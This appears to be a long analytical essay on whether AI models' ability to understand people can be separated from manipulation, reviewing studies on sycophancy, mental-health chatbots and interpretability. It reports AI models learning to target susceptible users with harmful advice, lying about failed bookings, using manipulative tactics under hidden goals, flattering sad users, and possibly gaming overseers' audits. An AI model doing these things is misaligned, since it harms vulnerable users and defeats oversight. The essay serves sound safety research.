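On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it praise almost anything. Users posted examples of it applauding bad business plans and decisions to stop taking medication, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was off. Its standard tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version.

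Some users were strongly attached to GPT-4o even without that update. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

### Learning which users to exploit

The GPT-4o update made the model flatter everyone, so the flattery was easy to notice. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that training on user approval could produce targeted manipulation, which is harder to notice. Its experiment is the clearest evidence linking a model's ability to infer users' traits with its ability to manipulate them.

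Researchers trained a small Llama model over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model decided whether each user would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the training made approved replies more likely. In the therapy scenario, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs. Most approved of replies that discouraged them, but a minority approved of encouragement. Each user's description contained clues about which kind of person they were, such as being independent or relying too much on the chatbot.

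Suppose that two users in every 100 belong to the minority. A model that discourages everyone pleases 98 users, one that encourages everyone pleases two, and one that can tell the groups apart pleases all 100. Rewarding a model for approval therefore also rewards it for working out who is susceptible. When only 2% of users were in the minority, the trained model learned, without being instructed to look for vulnerable people, to encourage harmful behaviour among them while giving the others appropriate advice.

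Premise 2 does hold here in a particular form, because inference allowed the model to exploit some users without losing the approval of the rest. However, the model needed much less than an understanding of the person. Williams and colleagues found that the effect persisted even when the descriptions did not say that the susceptible users were gullible, so any clue that correlated with approval seems to have been enough. A model can pick up such a pattern without knowing why these users approve, and removing that ability would be hard without also removing the ability to notice that a user is a beginner or in distress.

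An obvious weakness of the experiment is that its users were simulated, with another language model supplying their approval. Real people do not come with a paragraph describing their character, although an app that has stored months of their conversations may have something similar. The experiment also measured approval of harmful advice, not attachment. Training a model on conversation length or subscription renewals would create the same kind of incentive to capture users, but the experiment did not test this. Williams and colleagues cite a study with real people from the same period as support. In that study, Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings taught models to convince evaluators that wrong answers were right.

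The remedies tested worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a scenario about booking tickets, a model trained without this filter learned to lie about failed bookings, while one trained with it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

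Standard tests also missed the problem. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, because it behaved badly only with people who resembled that minority. ChatGPT's users noticed the flattery in the GPT-4o update within days, but if a model flattered only its most dependent users, hardly anyone else would see it, and the dependent users would be the least likely to complain.

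## Can the skill be separated from its misuse?

The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out susceptible users because its training rewarded it for doing so. Premise 3 is that better training cannot reliably prevent such misuse.

A counsellor who understands why the woman keeps unpacking her bag, and never uses this against her, shows that someone can have the skill without misusing it. The premise combines this with a separate question, whether anyone can have the skill without being able to misuse it. The counsellor could still frighten her client into staying. The client is safe because the counsellor doesn't want to do that and would lose her licence if she did.

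A yes to the first question is enough for a company worried about its own model's habits, but a company worried about fraudsters needs a yes to the second, because fraudsters will give the model their own goals.

### Honest children who learned to lie

The best causal evidence about people comes from a study of three-year-olds. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding and colleagues, 2015) tested whether learning about other people's beliefs makes children start to deceive. In the game, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, a child hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to. Children could win the sweet only by pointing to the wrong cup, and those who won ten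 could keep their favourite sticker.

The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds and randomly assigned them to six sessions of one of two types of training. One group learned about minds. For example, they saw a pencil box, found that it held something else, and were asked what another person would expect to find in it. The control group did exercises about the physical world. Afterwards, the children who had learned about minds began to deceive the experimenter consistently, far more than the control group, and were still doing so a month later.

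These children had learned that another person can believe something false, and the game gave them a reason to use that knowledge. Nobody had taught them to lie. In a 2018 experiment, Ding and colleagues did the reverse and found that teaching children to deceive in the game improved their theory of mind. It is hard to see how a child could understand false beliefs well enough to predict where Sally will look for her marble, but not well enough to hide a sweet.

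Lying to win a sticker in a game an adult set up is a normal part of growing up and hardly counts as misuse. In studies that compare children without training them, those with better theory of mind lie only slightly more than others. Gao, Chen and Huang (2024) note that children with better theory of mind also tend to be more helpful and more popular. The pattern may change with age. *Theory of Mind and Concealing vs. Forthcoming Communication in Adolescence* cites a study in which better theory of mind was associated with lying among younger children, but with telling only occasional lies, mostly to benefit someone else, among those entering adolescence.

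### Manipulative people are not unusually good at reading others

Adults differ in what they use their social skills for. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté, DeCelles and colleagues (2011) studied people's knowledge of how to manage emotions effectively. In one study, participants took points from a shared pool. Taking more improved a person's own chance in a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People who cared more about being kind and compassionate took fewer points, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions.

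The second study looked at Machiavellianism, a cynical and exploitative attitude to other people. Machiavellian employees were more likely to report mistreating their colleagues, for instance by embarrassing them in public. This link was also stronger among employees who knew more about managing emotions. As Côté puts it in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, “Emotional intelligence is not character.” Both studies measured existing differences between people, so they don't show that teaching someone the skill would make them kinder or crueller.

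If reading people well were a large part of what makes someone manipulative, manipulative people should be good at it. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people to see how three manipulative personality traits relate to empathy. A negative correlation means people with more of the trait tend to have less empathy.

| Trait | Cognitive empathy (knowing what others feel) | Affective empathy (sharing it) |
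|---|---|---|
| Narcissism (self-importance and entitlement) | 0.06, not statistically significant | −0.13 |
| Machiavellianism | −0.09 | −0.29 |
| Psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

None of the three traits is linked to a clear advantage in understanding others, and all three are linked to feeling less for them. These figures come from questionnaires, however, and manipulative people may not describe their empathy accurately or honestly. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) avoided half of this problem by pooling 42 studies that tested people's understanding with tasks. Among 7,463 people, those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse (a correlation of −0.13). These traits account for less than 2% of the variation in performance, so they barely help predict how well someone reads others.

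A 2026 study by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards separates understanding from caring in more detail. *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they gave questionnaires to 300 adults. Egocentric people understood others' feelings about as well as anyone and shared them about as much, but cared less about helping. Callous people neither shared others' feelings nor cared much. Only antisocial people, who tend to be aggressive and break rules, reported trouble seeing another person's point of view.

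These averages could hide a small group of manipulators who read people exceptionally well, because successful fraudsters seldom volunteer for psychology experiments. But little evidence supports the common view that manipulators owe their power to unusual insight. A lack of concern for the other person is more typical of them.

Most people who have the skill are decent, so among people it clearly exists without the misuse. But there is no sign that anyone has kept the skill while losing the ability to misuse it, and Ding and colleagues' study of children suggests that the skill and that ability develop together.

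### What carries over to a language model

To deceive someone, a child or a computer must represent what that person will wrongly believe. Children use social skill for whatever goals they have, and the same is probably true of computers.

The comparison between people and models fails when it comes to motives. Côté's participants had fairly stable characters when they played the lottery game, whereas one line of instructions can change a model's goal, and the same model can help a counsellor and a fraudster within the same minute. People who understand someone's pain also tend to feel some of it, and the personality research suggests (without proving) that this holds them back from misusing that understanding. A model is restrained only by its training and instructions.

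A model is easier to deal with than a person in one respect, because its developer can test it on thousands of people before release and retrain it if the results are bad.

### Giving a model a hidden goal

Google DeepMind ran such a test on its model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut and colleagues, reports nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. It is also the source of section 1's distinction between propensity (how often a model tries to manipulate) and efficacy (how far it changes people).

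Participants first gave their position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then either discussed the subject with Gemini for at least five turns or turned over a set of information cards. Afterwards, they gave their position again and faced two decisions that seemed to have real consequences:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus (up to $3 in the United States) to a campaign group.
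- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a professional adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
- In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with less risk of side effects. They could then consult a health adviser and spend their bonus on a trial supply.

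The researchers had invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

Gemini always had a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the risky fund. One version of its instructions also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. The other mentioned no tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compares a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading.

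To measure propensity, the researchers had a second model search Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, maligning other groups, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, because they had checked the second model against human raters only on that subject. The second model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the hidden goal.

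At a rate of 8.8% per reply, about 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one of the tactics if they occurred independently. The true figure is probably lower, since the tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations. Some of the flagged replies may also be false alarms, because an accurate warning about a policy's dangers can look like an appeal to fear. Still, Gemini sometimes used such tactics when nobody had asked for them and its instructions forbade deception.

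The study had no version in which Gemini simply tried to help, so it cannot show how often these tactics appear in ordinary use.

### Why more tactics did not mean more success

The next table compares the two versions of Gemini with the cards. "Hidden goal only" means the version whose instructions did not mention tactics.

| Subject | Strengthened an existing view | Switched to the other side | Agreed to a further step | Committed money |
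|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both beat the cards, and the version told to manipulate did best | Both versions beat the cards | No clear difference | Both versions beat the cards |
| Health | Hidden goal only did worse than the cards | The version told to manipulate did best | No clear difference | No clear difference |

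The policy results are the most informative, because the researchers counted tactics only in those conversations. Gemini used the tactics more than three times as often when told to, but did not detectably change more minds or get more signatures. Explicit instructions gave a clear advantage on only two outcomes, one in finance and one in health.

Part of the explanation is that some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common, and participants who received them were less likely to move towards Gemini's position. Those who heard Gemini malign other groups or cast doubt on their surroundings were more likely to. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing many of them. Causation could also run the other way, if Gemini used guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

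A simpler explanation is that the tactics did not account for most of the effect. The version with only a hidden goal used none of them in more than nine in ten replies, and it still beat the cards in policy and finance. Much of the effect may have come from ordinary argument, which would be consistent with Hackenburg and colleagues' results on factual claims.

Results also varied by subject and country. Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions. If so, training can make a model less effective, perhaps by making it duller. But the health cards were also unusually persuasive, possibly because they included purported quotes from other people who had tried the supplements, and this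 made them harder for Gemini to outperform.

Participants in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on nearly every outcome. In the policy and health studies, they were more willing to sign up or spend money, even though their existing views strengthened less. A developer that trained manipulation out of a model and confirmed this with British voters would not know whether the result held for Indian patients.

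### What training against manipulation can achieve

If a developer trained Gemini until the detector found no tactics, people would face fewer guilt trips and false deadlines. That would be worthwhile even if they made the same decisions, because manipulation itself wrongs people. But on this evidence, a model with a hidden goal might still move just as many savers into the risky fund by using selected facts and a friendly tone. The training could also teach the model tactics that the detector misses, as filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

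*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, suggests that certain tactics may be more likely than others to lead to harm. If further studies confirm this, developers could make training more efficient by concentrating on those tactics. That would not deal with a model that uses honest-sounding means to persuade people to harm themselves.

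Training a model to refuse hidden goals that work against its user looks more promising, because the harm in Sabour and colleagues' study depended on the model's goal. But many legitimate businesses give a chatbot a goal that the customer doesn't share. A shop wants its assistant to recommend the shop's products, and a gym wants its assistant to discourage cancellations. A rule strict enough to stop a fraudster would also stop the gym, though some people would welcome that. A looser rule could let through a fraudster who describes his business as a gym.

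In terms of behaviour, the answer to the first question is a qualified yes. Developers can build models that read people well and seldom manipulate them when given benign instructions. For Gemini, the answer to the second question is no. It was a finished commercial model with safety training, yet changing its instructions was enough to produce manipulative tactics in nearly a third of its replies.

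### Training a model to be warm

Changing one of a model's behaviors can unintentionally change others. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

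The warmer models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It rose by 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and by 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In the paper's example, a user says they are feeling down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, but the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

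Apart from the smallest model, the warm versions did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often, so the drop in accuracy was not a general loss of ability. Three of the models were also retrained on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. They became no less accurate overall, and one improved, so retraining itself did not cause the drop. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

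Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether warmth training changed how well the models read people. It did change how the models treated people, and for the worse when the user was sad. Unlike GPT-4o's sycophantic update, the training did not reward the models for winning users' approval. The researchers suggest that people are often slightly dishonest in their writing in order to be warm, so a model that learns warmth from human writing also learns dishonesty.

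The result is evidence both for and against premise 3. The models apparently still had the correct information, so training can make a model more flattering without changing what it can do. The cold training results suggest that a model can also do without the extra flattery and lose little accuracy, though people who want sympathy may be worse off. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but nobody yet knows whether this would keep a model both warm and honest. Standard tests would not have caught the problem, so a developer who made a counselling app friendlier might never notice that it had become less truthful with its saddest users.

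### Finding the user inside the model

Training changes a model's behaviour, but researchers can't tell from training alone what has changed inside the model. If they could find where it represents its user, or other people's beliefs, they might be able to remove the dangerous part directly.

Researchers often look inside a model with a probe, a simple program trained to predict something, such as the user's age, from the numbers that make up the model's internal activity. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probes on a version of Llama 2 using thousands of artificial conversations. The probes identified users' age, gender, education and social class with 94% to 98% accuracy. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), similar probes reached 100% accuracy after users had introduced themselves.

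A probe's high accuracy does not prove that the model represents its user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested how well a program could predict users' age and education by counting words and word fragments in the same kind of conversation, without a language model. The program scored 98% for age and 97% for education, compared with 98% and 96% for Chen and colleagues' probes. The probes may have picked up traces of the user's wording rather than a representation of the user, though Llama may still have one.

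A stronger test is to change the supposed picture and see whether the model's behaviour follows. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, did this with three small open models. They proceeded in four steps:

1. A model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, education and trust in AI.
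2. A learned filter, A, compresses the model's internal activity *h* into a much shorter list of 128 numbers, *v* = A*h*.
3. A second copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation, gets the same questions. Another learned filter, B, adds the short list to that copy's internal activity, which becomes *h* + B*v*.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy answers as the first one did.

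Since the second copy knows nothing else about the conversation, the 128 numbers must contain what the first copy inferred about the user. The researchers can then edit the numbers. For example, changing a user's apparent income from middle to low made a model recommend cheaper holidays.

In Llama 3.1, such edits switched the model's answer about the chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a more direct way of editing its activity and 13% for random changes. This is good evidence that the model represents its user's attributes and uses them in its answers. But changing one attribute also switched the model's answers about the others 37% of the time on average, which suggests that the attributes are hard to edit separately. An edit meant to stop a model from inferring that a user is poor might also change what it infers about her education.

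Holmov and colleagues' most important finding for premise 3 is that changing what a model inferred about the user's intentions also changed its willingness to refuse the same harmful request. A model that could not infer anything about its users might be worse at exploiting the woman with the packed bag, but it would also be worse at recognising the man who wants help exploiting her.

### Damaging theory of mind on purpose

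Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, tried to find the parameters that a model's theory of mind depends on. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and a small model has billions of them.

The researchers gave each model false-belief stories and estimated how much its error would grow if each parameter changed slightly. They selected the most sensitive parameters, excluded any that also mattered a lot for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining selected parameters with an average value. Without the exclusion step, the models' general command of language suffered badly.

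Changing about one parameter in 100,000 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score on theory-of-mind stories from 67% to 43%, and that of the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 from 65% to 48%. Random changes to the same number of parameters had no such effect. The researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most, so these falls are close to the worst case.

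If a tiny set of parameters controls theory of mind, a developer could target it to remove the ability. But besides impairing theory of mind, the damage made most of the models less accurate on a broad test of knowledge and worse at repeating a passage of text. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the mechanism these models use to track the order and position of words. When it fails, a model attends to the wrong parts of the text.

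The individual scores support this. The tests included control stories in which the character knows the truth, and many models got worse at those too. The instruction-trained Llama 3 improved on one kind of false-belief story, from 88% to 96%, but its score on stories with an open container fell from 41% to 17%. The model seems to have kept the concept of a false belief but may have lost track of details in the story, such as whether the character could see inside the container. Consistent with this, Yi and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores rose sharply once it had a reliable record of events.

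The method also failed on Jamba, which tracks word positions differently from the other models tested. Wu and colleagues found no set of parameters they could change to clearly lower its scores, and the changes they report made it slightly better at the stories. A method that cleanly removes the skill from one kind of model might therefore not work on another.

### What there would be to remove

None of these experiments tried to remove a model's ability to manipulate people while keeping its understanding of them. It isn't obvious what such an experiment would remove. One candidate is knowledge of manipulation tactics, but giving GPT-4o a list of them made no detectable difference to its success in Sabour and colleagues' study, so removing that knowledge might not make much difference either. Another is the ability to predict how a person will react to a remark, but a model needs that ability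 both to exploit the woman's fear of an empty flat and to mention the flat without frightening her.

The model's goals and habits are easier to change than the skill itself. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to set a model's warmth, and Holmov and colleagues cite work that uses similar vectors to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy. A developer might use them to detect when a model is starting to flatter a distressed user, and intervene. This would make misuse rarer but, like ordinary training, would leave the skill in place. On present evidence, selective removal is not feasible. However, the experiments used small models, and a better map of a larger one might reveal divisions that they missed.

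How much this supports premise 3 depends on who controls the model. The premise looks too pessimistic about a model's own unwanted behavior, because a developer that runs its own model can keep correcting that behavior and watch for its return. The premise is much stronger when the concern is someone who can retrain the model. Ibrahim and colleagues changed GPT-4o's manner with fewer than 4,000 example replies, through a service that OpenAI sold to customers, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same without asking permission.

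## What would be lost if models understood people less well?

Nobody can yet remove a finished model's understanding of people, but developers could try to build AI that never acquires it. This is the most radical form of restriction, so it is a good place to start when assessing the losses relevant to premise 4.

### AI without models of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to put more effort into this idea. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to do most of the intellectual work people do. By "human models" they meant whatever such a system learns about what people want, what they approve of and how they think.

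Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. Its engineers test it on invented cities, and the designs look excellent. If the AI knows a great deal about transport and very little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what engineers tend to approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good. They compare this AI to a student who revises from past exam papers, whose marks become a less and less reliable measure of how well they know the subject. The engineers then lose what the essay calls an independent audit, because the AI has learned to satisfy the judgement they use to check it.

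The argument also applies to anything an AI might do without its overseers' knowledge. A good model of their psychology would help it guess what mistakes they will make and what loopholes they will overlook. The essay warns that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small bug could turn one into the other. A system that had learned little about people would be further from manipulating them.

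In a conversation published in 2021 with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, Garrabrant later explained what he meant by closeness. He worried more that an overseer looking inside a system could not tell the two behaviours apart than that the system would slip from one into the other. He thought that with 20 years of work, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about people was doing so to manipulate them or for legitimate reasons.

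Shah had replied to the original essay that an AI without human models would be far less useful. If we listed every way an AI could behave, each bit of information about what people want would halve the list, so 10 bits would leave about one behaviour in 1,000 and 30 bits about one in a billion. A very useful assistant needs many bits, and a system that has them understands people well, even if nobody set out to teach it psychology. Developers who accepted a less useful AI would also have to stop everyone else from building the more useful kind, which would take either very strong international coordination or one developer far ahead of the rest.

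Shah's other objection concerns oversight. An AI learns far more about people when they correct its reasoning than when they only check its results. Avoiding human models therefore means giving up much of this correction, which might prevent more harm than keeping the AI ignorant of people would. Garrabrant accepted that close oversight teaches an AI about its overseers, but he expected much less from oversight than Shah did. Shah favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of scientific work that doesn't need a model of people.

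Kumar and Garrabrant had raised several of these difficulties themselves. A transport network is for people, so even describing the task reveals something about them. And if an AI could only prove theorems or manufacture things with atomic precision, it is not obvious how anyone would use it to make the future better. They did not consider their arguments decisive.

They also noted that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Chatbot developers went on to train on human text, so avoiding human models is no longer an option for language models. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, the company expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of this training. AlphaFold shows that narrow systems can still avoid human models, but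 it can't respond to written requests. The concern about audits still applies. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the therapy model learned which users would welcome harmful advice, and standard tests did not catch it.

### Following an instruction

Shah's point about usefulness applies even to simple requests. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act sensibly when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new part of the Spec covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone wants.

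In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI writes that a model fails its users if it obeys them only literally or tries only to please them in the moment. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The Spec's example is a user who may later regret an angry email. The model can mention this and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision already made.

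Suppose the woman with the packed bag asks a chatbot to write to a letting agent and cancel her viewing of a flat. A literal model writes the message. An overbearing model guesses that she is cancelling because she is afraid, and it refuses or writes something vaguer so that the viewing stays open. A model that followed the Spec might make the same guess but leave the decision to her, by writing the message and asking whether she would rather postpone. Making the model worse at guessing would prevent the overbearing reply, but it would also prevent the question about postponing.

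The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, which may differ from what its models do. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

A model needs the same kind of inference to protect people who are not in the conversation. Suppose the woman's suitor asks for a tender message telling someone who gets lonely at night that he can't visit until his bank releases some money. Nothing in the request is hazardous in itself. To suspect fraud, the model has to infer why he is writing and how she will read it. A filter that blocked every message mentioning both loneliness and money would also stop many honest couples. Holmov and colleagues found that a model's picture of the user's intentions affects whether it refuses, which suggests that such inferences matter in practice, but the finding doesn't show how often a commercial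 model would detect this fraud.

### Treating people in distress

Better access to a patient listener could do the most good in mental health. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 23% of people with depression in high-income countries, and 8% in poorer ones, receive minimally adequate treatment.

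The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot that a Dartmouth laboratory has been developing since 2019. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) studied 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, of whom 106 had unlimited access to Therabot for four weeks. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31% and eating-disorder concerns by 19%.

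These percentages measure change from the users' own starting point, so they include any recovery that would have happened without Therabot. Because the control group had no chatbot, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's understanding of each person and how much from having somewhere to write about one's feelings. The researchers warn that without oversight by clinicians, such chatbots can be dangerous to someone in crisis.

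*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial with a tougher comparison. It assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, the Kai group's average fell from 7.2 to 6.3, while the averages in both other groups rose from about 7.5 to 8.7. More than half of Kai's advantage therefore came from the other students getting worse. The group therapy had no detectable effect on anxiety, so Kai's better result is weak evidence of how it compares with good therapy. Kai users also gained more in well-being than either other group, and this lasted for at least three months among the 64% who were still answering questionnaires.

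Lonely students used Kai about twice as much as others, and they tended to improve more. This is encouraging, but they are also the people most at risk of becoming emotionally dependent on an app, and usage data alone can't show whether an app is relieving their loneliness or exploiting it. Licensed clinicians reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as signs of acute distress, a safeguard that many companion apps lack.

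Other trials suggest that these benefits may not depend much on a specialised tool. Kuta and colleagues assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT or no treatment for three weeks. Both chatbots lowered scores on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation compared with no treatment, with no clear difference between them. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots, but the result weakens the case for any law that would reserve emotional support for approved products.

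A smaller pilot suggests the opposite. In *GenAI-DBT*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 45 students one of three tools: a chatbot built around dialectical behaviour therapy (which teaches skills such as mindfulness), a general chatbot or a web page. Students kept up their practice in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot, 53% with the web page and 42% with the general chatbot. With about 15 students in each group, the differences could easily be due to chance.

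It is also unclear how much the benefits depend on understanding people. Older "rule-based" chatbots follow scripts and decision trees, inferring very little about their users. In *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, Du, Ren and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies and found that rule-based chatbots reduced depression by about 0.27 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. The estimate for language models was higher, at 0.41, but its plausible range ran from a large harm to a very large benefit, so the pooled studies don't show whether language models help more.

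The fact that users feel understood doesn't settle the matter either. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), another paper on Kai, found that students who felt a stronger working relationship with the chatbot used it more and improved more. But people may warm to an app because they are already feeling better. And in Kirk and colleagues' trial, a friendlier tone alone made people feel better understood, even though the model had no extra information about them.

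Even a well-designed app may not relieve psychological symptoms. The wellness app Flourish never pressed users to stay when De Freitas and colleagues audited it, but it had no effect on depression, anxiety or stress in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial with 486 students. The paper attributes this to the students' mostly good health at the start and the app's focus on prevention. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) still describes the usefulness and safety of general models in mental health care as uncertain. Restriction would risk a modest benefit for many people who have no other help, and nobody knows how much of that benefit depends on how well models understand people.

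### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The evidence of benefit is clearer for correcting false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims as true.

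Someone who believes the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a conspiracy because of the way a building fell needs different facts from someone who believes it because of suspicious share trading beforehand. The model therefore had to understand each person's reasons, but the participants had typed those out, so it did not need to infer their fears or personalities. In a follow-up, the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that the effect depended on its use of facts and evidence.

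A 2026 study by Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o could raise belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it could lower it, depending on which side it was told to argue. When it was also told to use only accurate information, it became much less able to spread them. The skill was dual-use, as advocates of restriction would expect, but the accuracy instruction reduced the harm without limiting the model's understanding of people.

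### Would a less perceptive model be safer?

Understanding people less well would make a model safer in one situation. If Williams and colleagues' model had been unable to identify the few users who approved of harmful advice, it would have received the most approval by advising everyone well.

That protection depends on what most users reward. A model that cannot tell users apart treats them all alike, so if its training rewards flattery on average, it will flatter by default, as GPT-4o did after the April 2025 update.

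A less perceptive model would also miss distress more often. The chatbots that named tall bridges for someone who had just lost their job missed the signs of distress, and a model with less insight would presumably do this more. It would also be slower to notice that it was doing harm. If a remark about living alone frightens the woman, her next message may be only two words long, and the model has to infer from them that something is wrong before it can change course. But perception alone is not enough. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues had trained to be warm made even more errors when users said they were sad, so noticing an emotion can make a badly trained model worse.

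Restriction would also hinder protective uses more than many harmful ones. A fraudster who already knows that his victim dreads an empty flat can tell the model so and ask for a suitable message. A companion app can send the same guilt-inducing line to everyone, without understanding each user. But a person in crisis may not say so, and a fraudster will not tell the model that he is deceiving someone, so the model has to infer these things unprompted. Restriction would also hinder a fraudster searching thousands of strangers for the loneliest, because he needs the model to infer who is lonely.

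### General social competence and knowledge of one person

Some of these benefits need only general social competence, meaning a sense of how people usually think, feel and talk. Others might need a detailed model of one individual, built from a record of that person's history and reactions.

| Benefit | What the model has to work out | What a long record of the person might add |
|---|---|---|
| Guided exercises for low mood | Which step comes next | Little, since scripted chatbots already help somewhat |
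| Correcting a false belief | Which evidence convinced this person | Little, if the person explains their reasons |
| Following an unclear instruction | What the user is trying to achieve | Past preferences, which can save asking |
| Spotting that a user plans to deceive someone | Why the user wants the message and how its target will read it | Signs of a pattern across several requests |
| Noticing a crisis | What a plain question may imply | How the message differs from the person's usual ones |
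| Emotional support over months | What the person avoids and what has helped before | Probably a good deal |

Most of the evidence of benefit is in the upper rows of the table. The Therabot and Kai trials compared a whole chatbot with no chatbot or with group therapy, so they did not isolate the effect of remembering a particular person. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, giving a model personal information made people less inclined to take its advice after the first session. On present evidence, limiting long-term profiles would sacrifice much less benefit than making models socially obtuse.

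The strongest reason to hesitate is in the row about crises. Suppose the woman usually sends long, joking messages, and one night asks only how to cancel her phone contract and find a new home for her cat. A model without access to her earlier messages might simply answer, while one with months of her private conversations would have reason to ask how she was. But an app designed to keep her talking could use the same conversations to work out which nights she finds hardest.

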